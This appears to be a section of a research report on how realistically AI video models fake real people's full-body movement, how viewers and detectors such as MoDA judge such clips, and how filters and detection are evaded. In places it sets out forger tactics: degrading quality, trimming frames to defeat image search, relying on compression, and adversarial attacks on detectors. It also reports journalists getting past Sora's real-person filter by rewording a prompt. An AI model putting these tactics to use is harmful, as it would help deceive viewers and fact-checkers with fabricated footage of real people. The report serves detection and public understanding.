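| Large video model | A photograph or other reference, sometimes only text | Text, sometimes with a closing frame or a motion reference |
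| Speaking avatar | A selfie and a voice recording | Typed words for the speech, the model for the gestures |

### The leading models, and what they allow with real people

Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash appears to have been the leading public video model in November 2026. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* reports that it ranked first on both video lists of Arena, where people compare results without knowing which model made them. In *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Oberoi (2026) repeats Google's claim that characters stay steadier throughout a clip. Google AI Ultra subscribers can use the model in the Gemini app, and Google Vids offers full 15-second clips at no extra cost.

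Positions on these lists change quickly. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video list in the top three in early September, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By mid-November, IT之家 listed it eighth, behind Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 in sixth and seventh. Voters may prefer a video for reasons other than realism.

A ranking of image-to-video models by the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE is closer to the concerns here, because someone faking a particular person will usually start from a picture. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) gives the scores from 23 October, before Gemini Omni 1.2 came out:

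| Model | Company | Score | Named as losing points to restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 71.46 | No |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | 67.38 | Yes |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 66.63 | No |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | 65.79 | No |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 64.63 | Yes |
| Kling V3 Pro | Kuaishou | 64.06 | No |

Some models returned no video for certain tasks because of rules on real people, length limits or content filters, and SuperCLUE gave them zero for those tasks. The ranking therefore partly reflects how permissive each model is, and Seedance 2.5 and Gemini Omni 1.1 may be more capable than their scores suggest. 快科技 names the restricted models only as examples, so the others may have restrictions too.

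Google's guide, written for version 1.1, says that developers can't upload pictures of "certain recognizable people". In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, they also can't upload pictures of minors, or edit or extend uploaded videos. Google DeepMind's model card says the model can change what people say in a video, but the company was holding this back. The speaking avatars can use only the account holder's likeness. Google also puts an invisible watermark in every video.

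These rules seem to protect famous people better than private individuals. Google doesn't say who counts as recognisable, but a filter can only recognise people it has some record of. For everyone else, Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* relies mainly on users, who must have the rights to any picture they upload and mustn't use the videos to deceive or harass. Software can't easily tell from a photograph whether the user has permission. Adults whose likeness another user generated in the Gemini app without consent can report it to Google afterwards, if they have a personal account and live where Google's selfie verification is available.

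ByteDance's safeguards also exist in large part because of famous people and their employers. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the company added new safeguards to Seedance after a dispute with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports on a study in which Seedance 2.5 blocked deepfakes of the actors Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt.

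None of these rules binds someone who runs a model on their own computer. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that at least one model with downloadable weights reached the top three for quality in a November ranking based on blind votes.

### Asking for a particular dance

The best evidence on whether these models can depict a specified act comes from journalists. In late 2025, The Markup and its parent organisation CalMatters tested four commercial models on nine dances. The models were OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes the method. The journalists ran each prompt once on each model with default settings, producing 36 videos.

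| Dance | Person and setting in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Apple dance, popular on TikTok in 2024 | A woman in a dance studio |
| Bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians | A Cahuilla woman in a ribbon skirt |
| Chicken dance | A teacher in a school gym |
| Fortification number 3, from the Horton technique of modern dance | A dancer in tights in a white studio |
| Jalisco folklórico | A woman in traditional dress in a Mexican square |
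| Macarena | A politician in a suit on a dance floor |
| Mashed Potato, from 1962 | A man in a satin shirt on a stage |
| Renegade, popular on TikTok in 2019 | Someone in pyjamas in a bedroom |
| Sprinkler | A person in a business suit on a dark stage |

A reviewer, with help from a second one where necessary, marked each video pass or fail on six questions:

- Did the person dance at all?
- Did they do the requested dance?
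- Did their appearance stay the same?
- Were the movements physically realistic?
- Did the setting match the prompt?
- Did the camera position match it?

Dancers who knew the cultural dances checked those videos. For the pop dances, the journalists compared the results with videos on YouTube.

None of the 36 videos showed the requested dance, though 35 showed someone dancing. The other, from Kling, showed the lower half of a body doing side lunges. Eleven videos had faults in appearance or movement, such as a head turning separately from its body or limbs melting and re-forming. Similar tests in late 2024 had produced more of these faults, and more obvious ones.

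With only 36 videos, a true success rate of up to about 8 percent would be compatible with no successes, even if the videos were independent trials. They weren't fully independent, since each dance appears four times, so the uncertainty is larger. The journalists also used ChatGPT to fit the prompts to OpenAI's guide for Sora, which might have put the other three models at a disadvantage. They didn't test prompts with a starting picture, the usual way to fake a real person.

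The videos were no more accurate when the journalists described the dances step by step. The errors therefore seem to come at least partly from difficulty turning a description into a precise sequence of movements, and not only from the models not knowing the dances' names.

The dancers' comments matter more for deception than the score of zero, because a forger who wants to show a politician dancing drunkenly at a party doesn't need any particular dance. Emma Andre, a choreographer, called Veo's version of the Horton dance "staggeringly lifelike", although it wasn't the movement in the prompt. Nadia Arambula, who teaches folklórico, saw that the footwork, posture and skirt movements were wrong, but said she had to pause the videos to catch some of the visual faults and might have missed them while scrolling through social media. If an expert might miss these faults, most other people probably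 would too.

Some filters were also easy to get round in the test. Sora 2 rejected a prompt for a politician dancing the Macarena but accepted it when the journalists replaced the politician with "man in a suit". Veo flagged similar prompts in two of Google's apps, but not when the journalists sent them through its developer interface.

The Markup's result applies to models from late 2025. Since then, Google has replaced Veo 3.1 with Gemini Omni as its leading video model, and Kuaishou has released Kling 4.0. Rogers refers to OpenAI's Sora app as defunct. In November 2026, DoNews tested Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview on a fight in an office, using a prompt that specified the action every few seconds, including a particular kung fu block. DoNews chose a fight because blows look weak when a model handles physics badly, which is a different test from reproducing a known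 dance. *HumanScore*, by Fang, Xiang and colleagues, measures whether generated bodies move in biomechanically plausible ways, but a body could do that while performing the wrong dance.

Newer models may still have trouble. Google DeepMind's model card, from May 2026, lists scenes with complex motion as a remaining challenge. But the computer scientist James O'Brien told The Markup that developers can improve a model enormously within months once they concentrate on a particular weakness, so a model released in November 2026 might not also score zero.

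### Compared with motion transfer

Motion transfer is much more precise than motion generation, because the driving video fixes the posture in every frame. Even Dreamina's *5 Best AI Dance Video Generators for Motion Transfer in 2026*, a marketing page for ByteDance's video service, warns customers that prompting a dance is different from transferring one. A user of motion generation can run the same request again and pick the best result, but can only choose among the movements the model produces. A forger who needs an exact movement, such as a sentence in sign language or a gang's hand sign, would do better with a driving video.

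Precision matters less for ordinary acts. A forger who wants to show the woman entering a building, accepting an envelope or shoving a stranger needs only a believable version, which motion generation can produce without anyone performing it. With motion transfer, the forger has to find a suitable clip or act out the scene, which is easy for a walk but harder for a fall down the stairs or a fight between several people. Acting out the scene may also require accomplices, who could later talk.

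Motion generation also leaves no driving video for a fact-checker to find, but the photograph may still be traceable. If the forger used it as the opening frame, the video starts with a near copy of it, and a reverse image search on that frame might find the original. The forger can prevent this by cutting off the first second, or by using the photograph only as a reference for the woman's appearance, so no frame has to match it. When someone has extended real footage, the original recording would show what happened after the point where the fake begins, provided the camera kept running and the forger doesn't have the only copy.

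## What realism means for a moving body, and how it is measured

In 2022, Brooks and colleagues wrote that full-body synthesis was "still far away from deceiving human eyes". They said researchers could synthesize the face alone or the body alone well, but the face in a high-definition full-body video tended to lack precision. They cited no experiment with viewers. Researchers have since run several, with quite different results. These are easy to misread because people in this field use "realistic" to mean at least five things.

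### Five meanings of realism

| Meaning | Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Intact frames | Is each frame sharp, with a normal face and hands? | Image scores such as FID |
| Temporal coherence | Do the face, clothes and street stay the same? | Video scores such as FVD, comparison of frames |
| Possible movement | Could a human body move like that? | Biomechanical tests |
| Likeness | Does it look like this particular person? | Identity similarity |
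| Being taken for real | Does a viewer think a camera recorded it? | Real-or-fake judgements |

A video can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the woman in the street has her arm by her side in one frame and straight above her head in the next. Both frames are sharp, and her jacket hasn't changed. But if her arm is 65 centimetres long, her hand has travelled about two metres in a twenty-fourth of a second, an impossible speed of 49 metres a second.

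Genuine footage from a cheap security camera may be blurred and jerky, yet most viewers would accept it as real. A forger can exploit this by lowering the quality of a fake until its faults are no longer visible. Likeness to a particular person is a separate matter, since an otherwise flawless video that gives a woman the wrong shoulders might convince strangers but not her sister.

### Scores for frames, clips and faces

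FID, the distance between collections of images that researchers also use for pose transfer, is easier to understand if the recognition network gives only one number per image. The formula then reduces to

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average of that number and $\sigma$ its spread, for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. If both collections average 5, but the real images have a spread of 2 and the generated ones a spread of 1, the distance is 1. The generated images are typical enough but too much alike.

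FVD, the Fréchet video distance, applies the same formula to whole clips, using a network trained to recognise actions in video. The network responds to movement as well as appearance, so flicker or strange motion can raise the distance. But FVD scores a collection of clips, so one impossible arm movement among a thousand good clips barely changes the average or the spread, and the score doesn't show which clip contains the error. Fang and colleagues similarly object that such distances help to rank systems but don't explain what is wrong with a movement.

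More direct measures of temporal coherence compare a network's description of the person in different frames of one clip. A photograph repeated 120 times would get a perfect score, so a model can improve its score by making people move less.

For likeness, researchers usually run a face recognition network on the source image and on frames of the video. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the similarity is

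$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This measures only the face. The woman could come out ten centimetres too tall, or walk in a way that her friends would find odd, without any effect on the score.

The complaint about imprecise faces now applies much less, at least when the face is large. Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026), in *SynthForensics*, made 20,445 videos of people with eight freely available models. A program that looks for 68 landmarks on each face confidently located all of them in 88.6 percent of the frames, compared with 93.2 and 89.1 percent for two sets of real videos. The best of nine earlier collections of synthetic video reached 50.9 percent. Part of the improvement came from selection, because people inspected every video and redid the bad ones, and when a video started from a picture,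 the researchers chose one with a large, sharp, centred face.

A face is harder to generate in a full-body shot because it takes up less of the frame. An adult's head is about an eighth of their height, so a person who fills most of a frame 1,080 pixels high has a head about 120 pixels high. If the model works on a latent eight times smaller in each direction, the head is only about 15 cells high, and all the detail of the eyes and mouth has to come from those cells.

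### Testing whether a body could move that way

Fang and colleagues first published HumanScore in April 2026 to measure the third kind of realism. They asked thirteen video generators for 51 types of movement, from easy to hard, each in a gentle and an intense version. All 102 prompts specified one person, the whole body in view, a plain indoor studio and a fixed camera. This makes the body easier to measure but leaves out crowds, moving cameras and people who walk behind furniture.

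Software then fits a 3D skeleton and a body surface to each video, and six checks look for faults:

- extra arms, hands, legs or feet
- bones that change length
- joints that bend too far or the wrong way
- body parts that pass through each other
- joints or limbs that move faster than a human could move them
- sudden accelerations, which show up as jitter

Most of the checks combine their results in the same way:

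$$\text{Score} = 100\,(1 - 0.5f - 0.3s - 0.2p)$$

Here $f$ is the share of frames with a fault, $s$ is the average severity of those frames from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the longest unbroken run of faulty frames as a share of the clip. Suppose a third hand appears for 12 consecutive frames of a 120-frame clip, with a severity of 0.5. Then $f$ and $p$ are both 0.1, and the score is 78. If the hand appears in only one frame, the score rises only to 84, because $s$ is averaged over the faulty frames alone. This scoring seems reasonable for judging whether a movement is possible, but a viewer might never notice that one frame.

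Fang and colleagues set the thresholds using 100 laboratory recordings of 17 people. These recordings scored 99.77 on average. They then applied the same thresholds to 51 real internet videos, one for each type of movement. The table shows these real videos and seven of the generators. The other six generators scored between 81.0 and 89.1 overall.

| | Extra limbs | Bone length | Joint range | Self-collision | Speed | Smoothness | Overall |
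|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 100 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 89.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 96.2 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro fast | 94.2 | 93.6 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro | 89.3 | 92.6 | 82.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 95.9 | 90.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 80.6 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 89.3 |
| Veo 3.1 fast | 78.4 | 90.8 | 74.5 | 87.5 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 86.8 |
| Wan 2.6 | 85.8 | 93.3 | 77.5 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
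| Sora 2 | 91.9 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 83.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 81.7 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 88.5 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 80.1 | 92.5 | 74.8 |

The overall gap between the best generator and real video is less than four points, but the scores on individual checks are more informative. Real people's bones don't change length, so the eight points that real videos lose on that check must come mostly from errors in fitting the skeleton. It therefore means little that several generators score higher than real videos there. On joint range, real videos score almost 100 and no generator scores above 87, so impossible bends are the clearest difference between real and generated bodies in this test. Even that difference may be partly a fitting error, since the software has more trouble fitting a skeleton to a distorted picture, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

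The illustrated faults include an elbow bent the wrong way as a person leans back (HunyuanVideo), a sudden drop in the middle of a tumbling routine (Wan 2.6) and duplicated limbs in a cartwheel (Pika). Scores fell as the movements got harder, so walking is a safer choice for a forger than gymnastics.

A generator can produce good images but poor movement. Fang and colleagues compared their rankings of the generators with rankings for image quality, attractiveness and consistency of the subject. The ranking for whether poses were possible agreed closely with all three, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, but the ranking for speed and smoothness hardly agreed with them, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.35. Sora 2, for example, mostly avoided extra limbs but had the lowest smoothness score of the thirteen generators.

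HumanScore does not measure forces. Fang and colleagues tried to test balance and contact with the ground, but gave up because depth is too uncertain in video from one camera. A figure whose feet slide, or who seems to weigh nothing, can therefore score well. The generators tested are also mostly from 2025 and include none of the leading models of November 2026. Seedance and Kling both now have newer versions.

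About 1,200 votes by AI and biomechanics researchers ranked the generators in nearly the same order as HumanScore did. This supports HumanScore's ranking, but the voters compared generated videos with each other, so the votes don't measure whether they would have recognised any single video as fake.

### What a preference vote measures

Engineers who build motion transfer systems mostly test them by asking viewers which video they prefer. *AnyCrowd* (2026), a paper on animating several people at once, describes a typical test. Twenty volunteers saw a source image and six generated videos, and picked the best for realism and for likeness. They did this 15 times, and the choices never included a real video.

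The test in the *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* is larger. The Kling Team prepared 150 cases, each with a source image of one person or character and a driving video of another. Viewers compared Kling's result with a competitor's and voted good, same or bad, from Kling's point of view. The majority decided each case. With $G$, $S$ and $B$ for the number of cases with each verdict, the reported ratio is

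$$\frac{G+S}{B+S}$$

so 1 means that the two systems are level.

| Kling-MotionControl's ratio for | Against Dreamina | Against Runway Act-Two | Against Wan-Animate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 3.44 | 16.25 | 4.00 |
| Visual quality | 3.33 | 8.00 | 6.43 |
| Smoothness and stability | 1.92 | 4.64 | 1.77 |
| Likeness | 1.56 | 2.95 | 3.07 |
| Motion accuracy | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.34 |
| Expression accuracy | 1.20 | 4.50 | 1.16 |

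If $r$ is the ratio, Kling's share of outright wins must lie between $1 - 1/r$ (when it never loses) and $r/(r+1)$ (when there are no ties). The ratio of 16.25 against Runway Act-Two therefore means that Kling won about 94 percent of cases, not that it was sixteen times better. It won 75 to 80 percent against Wan-Animate and 71 to 77 percent against Dreamina. For motion accuracy against Dreamina, the ratio of 1.05 allows anything from 5 to 51 percent, so most cases could have been ties, or the two systems could have split them almost evenly.

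Majority voting also exaggerates small differences. If six in ten viewers preferred Kling's version in every case, Kling would win all 150. The Kling Team doesn't say how many people voted on each case.

How much better Kling does than Dreamina depends on what viewers are asked to judge. They clearly preferred Kling's videos overall but found them hardly more accurate at copying the movement. Their preference seems to come mainly from the look of the picture, where the ratio was 3.33. For a forger who needs an exact gesture, the two systems may be about equally useful.

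None of these numbers measures how often a viewer would take one of Kling's videos for real footage. Viewers could prefer one model's videos 94 percent of the time whether they recognised every video as fake or none of them. To find out how often viewers are fooled, the Kling Team would have to mix in real recordings and ask viewers which videos were real.

Leotta and colleagues did something close to this, and the same videos got very different results depending on what they were compared with. Their 118 raters watched pairs of clips and answered questions about both.

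| Videos from *SynthForensics* | Against other synthetic videos | Against real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for overall quality | 71.5% | 27.2% |
| Preferred for realism | 76.5% | 23.8% |
| Marked as possibly fake | 37.5% | 40.2% |

Raters usually didn't prefer the system's videos to real footage (second column), although the first column alone would make it look like a clear winner. This doesn't prove that the system performed poorly, since raters left about 60 percent of the synthetic videos unmarked even when a real one was beside them (last row). Only ten of the 110 pairs included a real video, and most clips centre on the face, so the exact percentages could be quite different for whole bodies.

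### Can viewers tell?

The largest experiment with the whole body in view is Runway's *The Turing Reel*, from January 2026. The company took stock videos in five categories, including full-body human motion, and gave the first frame of each to its model Gen-4.5, which generated a continuation. This is close to how someone would fake a video of a real person from a photograph. Each of 1,043 participants judged ten real and ten generated clips, all five seconds long.

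Participants were right 57.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were right on 58 to 65 percent of clips of people, depending on the type, and on 45 to 47 percent of clips of animals and architecture. Runway doesn't give a separate figure for full-body movement.

Runway sells video generation, so it benefits from a result like this. But it used the model's first attempt every time, whereas a forger can make twenty versions and publish the best.

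Runway's headline claim that over 90 percent of people couldn't reliably tell the difference is weaker than it sounds, and the average accuracy of 57.1 percent is a better guide. Runway counted people as successful only if they got at least 15 of 20 answers right, and 9.5 percent did. But if every participant had the same 57.1 percent chance of being right on each clip, about 8 percent would reach 15 by luck, so the 9.5 percent needn't be especially skilled. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time would also fail this test in three out of four attempts.

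Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people on 36 silent clips of film scenes, history and natural environments. Some of the clips show people, but the study wasn't about bodies. Overall accuracy was 60 percent. Participants recognized 79 percent of the clips that a model had made from a still image as synthetic, but only 43 percent of those made from text.

Sarfraz and colleagues used Google's Veo 3 for the text clips and a different model, LTX Video, for the image clips, so the gap may reflect the quality of the two models and doesn't show that animated photographs are easier to spot. Runway's participants caught only 56 percent of its clips, which also started from images.

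Two smaller studies had different results. *Seeing is no longer Believing* (Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues, 2026), a student poster from Maastricht University, reports 52.4 percent accuracy on clips from Google's Veo and an OpenAI model. Accuracy seems to have been lowest for clips of individual people (48 percent) and highest for crowds (62 percent). In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people were 80.8 percent accurate, but the average on the fakes in one selected group of clips was only 46 percent. The choice of clips can evidently affect accuracy more than the choice of viewers.

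For deception, it helps to look at how often viewers accept each kind of clip as real, and not just at overall accuracy:

| Study | Participants | Real clips accepted as real | Fake clips accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, Gen-4.5 from an image | 1,043 | 58% | 44% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 from text | 87 | 64% | 57% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, LTX Video from an image | 87 | 64% | 21% |
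| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | 24 | 88% | 27% |

Viewers accepted Veo 3's clips as real nearly as often as they accepted real ones. But in the two larger studies they rejected around four in ten real clips, probably because the task made them suspicious. Someone scrolling through a feed has no such warning and would presumably accept more clips of both kinds.

The 2022 verdict is therefore out of date for short clips. When a good model has animated a person, people who know that some of the videos are fake and are trying to spot them do only moderately better than guessing. Runway's 58 to 65 percent is the best estimate available for clips of people, but it comes from one company and one model, and a longer clip gives the model more time to make a mistake. Runway, Sarfraz and Sprenger all tested movement that a model had invented or extended. They didn't test motion transfer, for which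 the evidence is mostly preference votes.

### What moving dots show

People are very good at reading human movement, which makes these results a little surprising. Psychologists study this ability with point-light displays, which show only dots at the joints of a moving person. According to *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), which summarises some of this research, the dots alone give a vivid impression of a person walking, viewers can often tell the walker's sex from them, and even young infants can interpret them. People also notice small departures from the normal pattern. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) cites Johansson's 1973 work for the claim that the ability is universal and needs no training. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues add in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) that current AI models that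 process images cannot interpret such displays as people do.

This sensitivity should help viewers less with motion transfer than with motion generation. In motion transfer, the dots would come from a real dancer. If the software copies them accurately, the movement is natural, though a viewer might notice that it doesn't suit the new body. In motion generation, the model has to generate the path of every dot itself.

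The closest experiment on deepfakes fits this reasoning, but it tested faces. Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026), in *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, turned 20 real videos and 20 face swaps into moving dots on a black background. Their 89 participants were right 50.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A face swap largely keeps the movements of the person in the footage, so the dots contained few signs that a video was fake. Murphy and colleagues did find small irregularities in the timing of the fake expressions, but the participants' accuracy didn't depend on them.

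The evidence that viewers notice a difference is better for invented movement. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied recorded and computer-generated gestures to seven figures, from a stick figure to a photorealistic person. The recorded gestures came from people giving 20-second talks. In the first experiment, 131 participants rated the recorded gestures as more human, more likeable and better matched to the speech than the generated ones. In later experiments, the difference between recorded and generated gestures was clearest on the photorealistic figure.

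So a more realistic body seems to make viewers less forgiving of bad movement. This could work against a forger, because every improvement in skin and clothing would make a stiff gesture stand out more. But Du and colleagues asked people to rate gestures by animated figures that nobody would mistake for a recording. Viewers who find a movement slightly unnatural would not necessarily conclude that a video is fake, since real people often move awkwardly too, especially in front of a camera.

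Participants in Runway's study did better on people than on animals or buildings, so this sensitivity may have helped them. But they may instead have noticed a strange hand or mouth. Viewers in *FakeParts* (2025) who explained why they had called a video fake often mentioned faults in the face or body, such as mismatched expressions, inconsistent eye and lip movements, and odd blending. To test the sensitivity directly, researchers could reduce real and generated full-body videos to dots and ask viewers to tell them apart, but none of these studies did.

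Viewers may miss faults mainly because they are looking elsewhere. In the eye-tracking study *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), participants' average accuracy was 66.4 percent, and those who failed to recognise a generated video had looked more at parts of the picture away from the fault. The videos showed physical scenes, not people, but a human face probably makes the problem worse. Du and colleagues blurred the faces in their main experiments because faces draw attention away from gestures. A viewer watching the woman's face could easily miss an elbow that bends the wrong way for a third of a second.

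## Detecting full-body fakes

People watching short clips recognise an animated person as fake only moderately more often than they would by guessing, so platforms and fact-checkers also need detection software. Most deepfake detectors specialise in faces, and the cues they usually look for are weak or missing when a model has generated the whole picture.

### Why face detectors lose their cues

A face swap puts generated pixels next to filmed ones. The two differ slightly in qualities such as noise and sharpness, which leaves a seam around the face. Face X-ray, an established detector, searches for that seam. In full-body synthesis, one model usually generates the face, neck and background together, so there is no seam. Even after Liu and colleagues retrained Face X-ray on the full-body fakes from *Stop My Dancing!*, its accuracy was only 57.1 percent, and it wrongly flagged 42 percent of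 the real clips.

Software such as Wan-Animate can put a generated person into real footage. This leaves a seam around the whole body, which a detector that examines only the face would miss.

Another cue is how steadily the eyes move. Older face-swap programs handled each frame separately, so the eyes jittered. In 30 clips of each type, Liu and colleagues found that gaze direction jumped about in face swaps, varied moderately in real video and was very smooth in full-body fakes. A detector that searches for jitter would therefore miss the full-body fakes. However, their smoothness also distinguishes them from real video, and a gaze-based detector reached 87.6 percent accuracy after Liu and colleagues retrained it.

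Face detectors can learn new cues, but these often work on only one generator. RECCE, the best of the older detectors in these tests, reached 91.7 percent on fakes from generators in its training data. When Liu and colleagues trained it only on fakes from Animate Anyone, it caught 15.6 percent of the fakes from MusePose, even though MusePose builds on Animate Anyone's design.

### What a moving body uncovers

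If the woman in the street is standing in front of a shop door in her photograph and steps aside in the video, the model has to invent the part of the door that was behind her and draw the edge of her moving body against it. It also has to invent the underside of an arm that she raises. Liu and colleagues found that diffusion models leave unusual fine detail in such places, mainly around the person's outline and where the movement is large.

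A high-pass filter makes this detail easier to find by removing everything that changes gradually. A simple one takes three neighbouring pixels, doubles the middle value and subtracts the other two:

| Brightness of three pixels | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 102, 104 (smooth shading) | 204 − 100 − 104 | 0 |
| 100, 106, 100 (one odd pixel) | 212 − 100 − 100 | 12 |

Liu and colleagues built a detector called MoDA around this idea. It works in four steps:

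1. It passes each frame through high-pass filters that it has adjusted during training.
2. It compares the filtered frame with the ordinary one, place by place.
3. It gives more weight to suspicious regions, such as the outline of a moving arm.
4. It combines coarse and fine detail into a probability that the frame is fake, averages this over the clip and flags the clip if the average is above 0.5.

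For the second step, let $r_i$ and $s_i$ be the network's descriptions of the ordinary and filtered frames at place $i$. MoDA calculates their similarity, $S_i$, with the formula researchers use to compare faces. It multiplies $s_i$ by $S_i$ and a learned constant, then adds the result to $r_i$. This connects an odd patch of fine detail to what the picture shows there, such as a sleeve.

Tests with parts of MoDA removed suggest that it loses less accuracy on unfamiliar generators when it relies on fine detail than when it relies on the ordinary picture. Accuracy fell from 94.5 percent on known generators to 73.1 percent on others with the ordinary picture alone, but only from 91.6 to 84.5 percent with the filtered picture alone. The full system scored 98.1 percent on known generators and 86.1 percent on others.

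This doesn't prove that invented background is the reason, since a high-pass filter also responds to traces of compression and resizing. But MoDA gives the most weight to regions with pronounced movement, as expected if the explanation is right.

### How well MoDA works

The dataset contains 30,122 synthetic clips from six generators and 1,363 real videos. No portrait or driving movement appears in both the training and test data, so a detector can't succeed by memorizing a face or movement. The main tests use the three generators with the best picture quality: MimicMotion, MusePose and Animate Anyone.

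| Test | MoDA | RECCE | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known generators | 94.8% | 81.6% | Correct verdicts |
| Training on one generator, testing on all three | 89.1% | 66.2% | Fakes caught |
| Two commercial systems absent from training | 81.94% | 52.58% | Fakes caught |
| Clips from the open internet | 78.13% | 52.0% | Correct verdicts |

Liu and colleagues summarise all four results as accuracy, but the two middle rows count only fakes. A detector that labelled every video fake would score 100 percent on those rows. The first row averages results on unaltered clips (97.3 percent) and on clips altered by compression, noise, visual effects or face reenactment.

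The 89.1 percent also includes tests on the same generator that supplied the training fakes. Without those, the average falls to 84.6 percent, and the worst combination gives 68.2 percent. MoDA wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of real clips in the main test and 4.1 percent on average in the tests across generators. Many of these errors came from motion blur, which can resemble the traces of a fake.

The cue should be weaker in a video of someone standing still and talking, because less of the background comes into view. Liu and colleagues tested this with 50 fakes that used movements from TED talks. MoDA caught 96.3 percent of them, compared with 99.1 percent of the 50 dance fakes with the most movement and 96.1 percent of the 50 with the least. They attribute this to speakers' gestures, which, even when small, expose parts of the body that the photograph doesn't show.

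That is encouraging, but the speech clips came from MusePose and Animate Anyone, which MoDA had been trained on. Its errors on the internet clips were concentrated among videos with little movement, very small figures or heavy compression. Slow movement may therefore matter more when the generator was not in its training data.

The internet test is the closest to real use, but it probably leaves out the best fakes. Liu and colleagues found candidates through hashtags such as #AI-Generated, and two people then had to agree that a clip was a full-body fake. The test would therefore miss a fake that nobody had labelled as AI and that looked real to both of them.

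After a little extra training on three labelled clips, MoDA caught 95.10 percent of the fakes from the commercial systems, up from 81.94 percent. But somebody has to notice that a new generator exists and obtain examples before MoDA can adapt to it.

The fine detail also differs between generators, and MoDA correctly identified which of the three had been used in 91.5 percent of cases. An investigator could use these differences to link several fakes to the same program, but not to the same person.

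A forger can also alter a finished fake to hide its traces. With small changes, an attacker with full access to the detector MoDA reduced its accuracy to below 50 percent, and attacks prepared on a similar detector worked almost as well. Larger changes visibly damage the picture, which limits how much an attacker can alter. Training MoDA on altered examples restored part of the lost accuracy.

### New generators and compressed copies

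The detector that Chan and colleagues released with their dancing system in 2018 already scored highly on that system's fakes. It judged pairs of consecutive frames, so it could use both faults within a frame and changes between frames. They trained it on YouTube dance videos of 48 people and fakes of the same people, then tested it on 14 others. It was right 95.7 percent of the time when the movement came from the same person, and 97.0 percent when it came from the ballerina Misty Copeland.

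Chan and colleagues judged a whole video by multiplying the probabilities for all its pairs of frames. If the detector gives each of ten pairs a 60 percent chance of being fake, the product is $0.6^{10}$ for "fake" and $0.4^{10}$ for "real". The first is about 58 times larger, so a slight suspicion about each pair becomes near certainty about the video. This exaggerates the evidence, because a wrinkle that looks odd in one pair will probably look odd in the next. More importantly, they tested the detector only on fakes from their own system.

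In *HumanForge*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on a much larger scale, with 18,849 synthetic videos of people that they made using 16 generators and editing models. Motion transfer systems such as One-to-All Animation and Kling produced 5,611 of the videos. The rest include people speaking in sync with a sound recording, people handling objects or interacting, and videos edited from text.

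| Detector | Known generators | Trained on one generator, tested on the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 99.78% | 62.80% |
| Effort | 99.65% | 60.68% |
| DeMamba | 98.14% | 58.75% |
| ResNet, a standard image network | 79.90% | 52.12% |

The best detector is nearly perfect on generators it was trained on but only 13 percentage points better than guessing on others. Training on a motion transfer system helps slightly. OmniAID's average for the five motion transfer systems is about 66 percent.

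MoDA's 84.6 percent is much higher, but the two tests aren't comparable. Xu and colleagues count verdicts on both real and fake videos, and they test on very different kinds of generation. In this test, Liu and colleagues count only how many fakes from three related generators were caught. Running MoDA on HumanForge would allow a direct comparison, but neither team did this.

Compression also makes fakes harder to detect. Heavy compression reduced OmniAID's accuracy from 99.78 to 75.59 percent, even on known generators, although light compression barely affected it. The best detectors depend on fine detail, which compression discards to save space. A forger needs no technical skill to exploit this, because messaging apps and repeated uploads compress videos.

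General AI models that accept video are not reliable detectors. Xu and colleagues tested six of them on the videos without special training, and the models' average accuracy ranged from 52 to 61 percent.

### Using the movement as evidence

A detector that examines movement could avoid this dependence on fine detail. He, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPhys*, follow many small points through a video and measure the paths they take. For each path, the software calculates how tightly it bends, how fast its direction changes and how abruptly its acceleration changes. The last quantity, called jerk, is

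$$j_t = p_{t+3} - 3p_{t+2} + 3p_{t+1} - p_t$$

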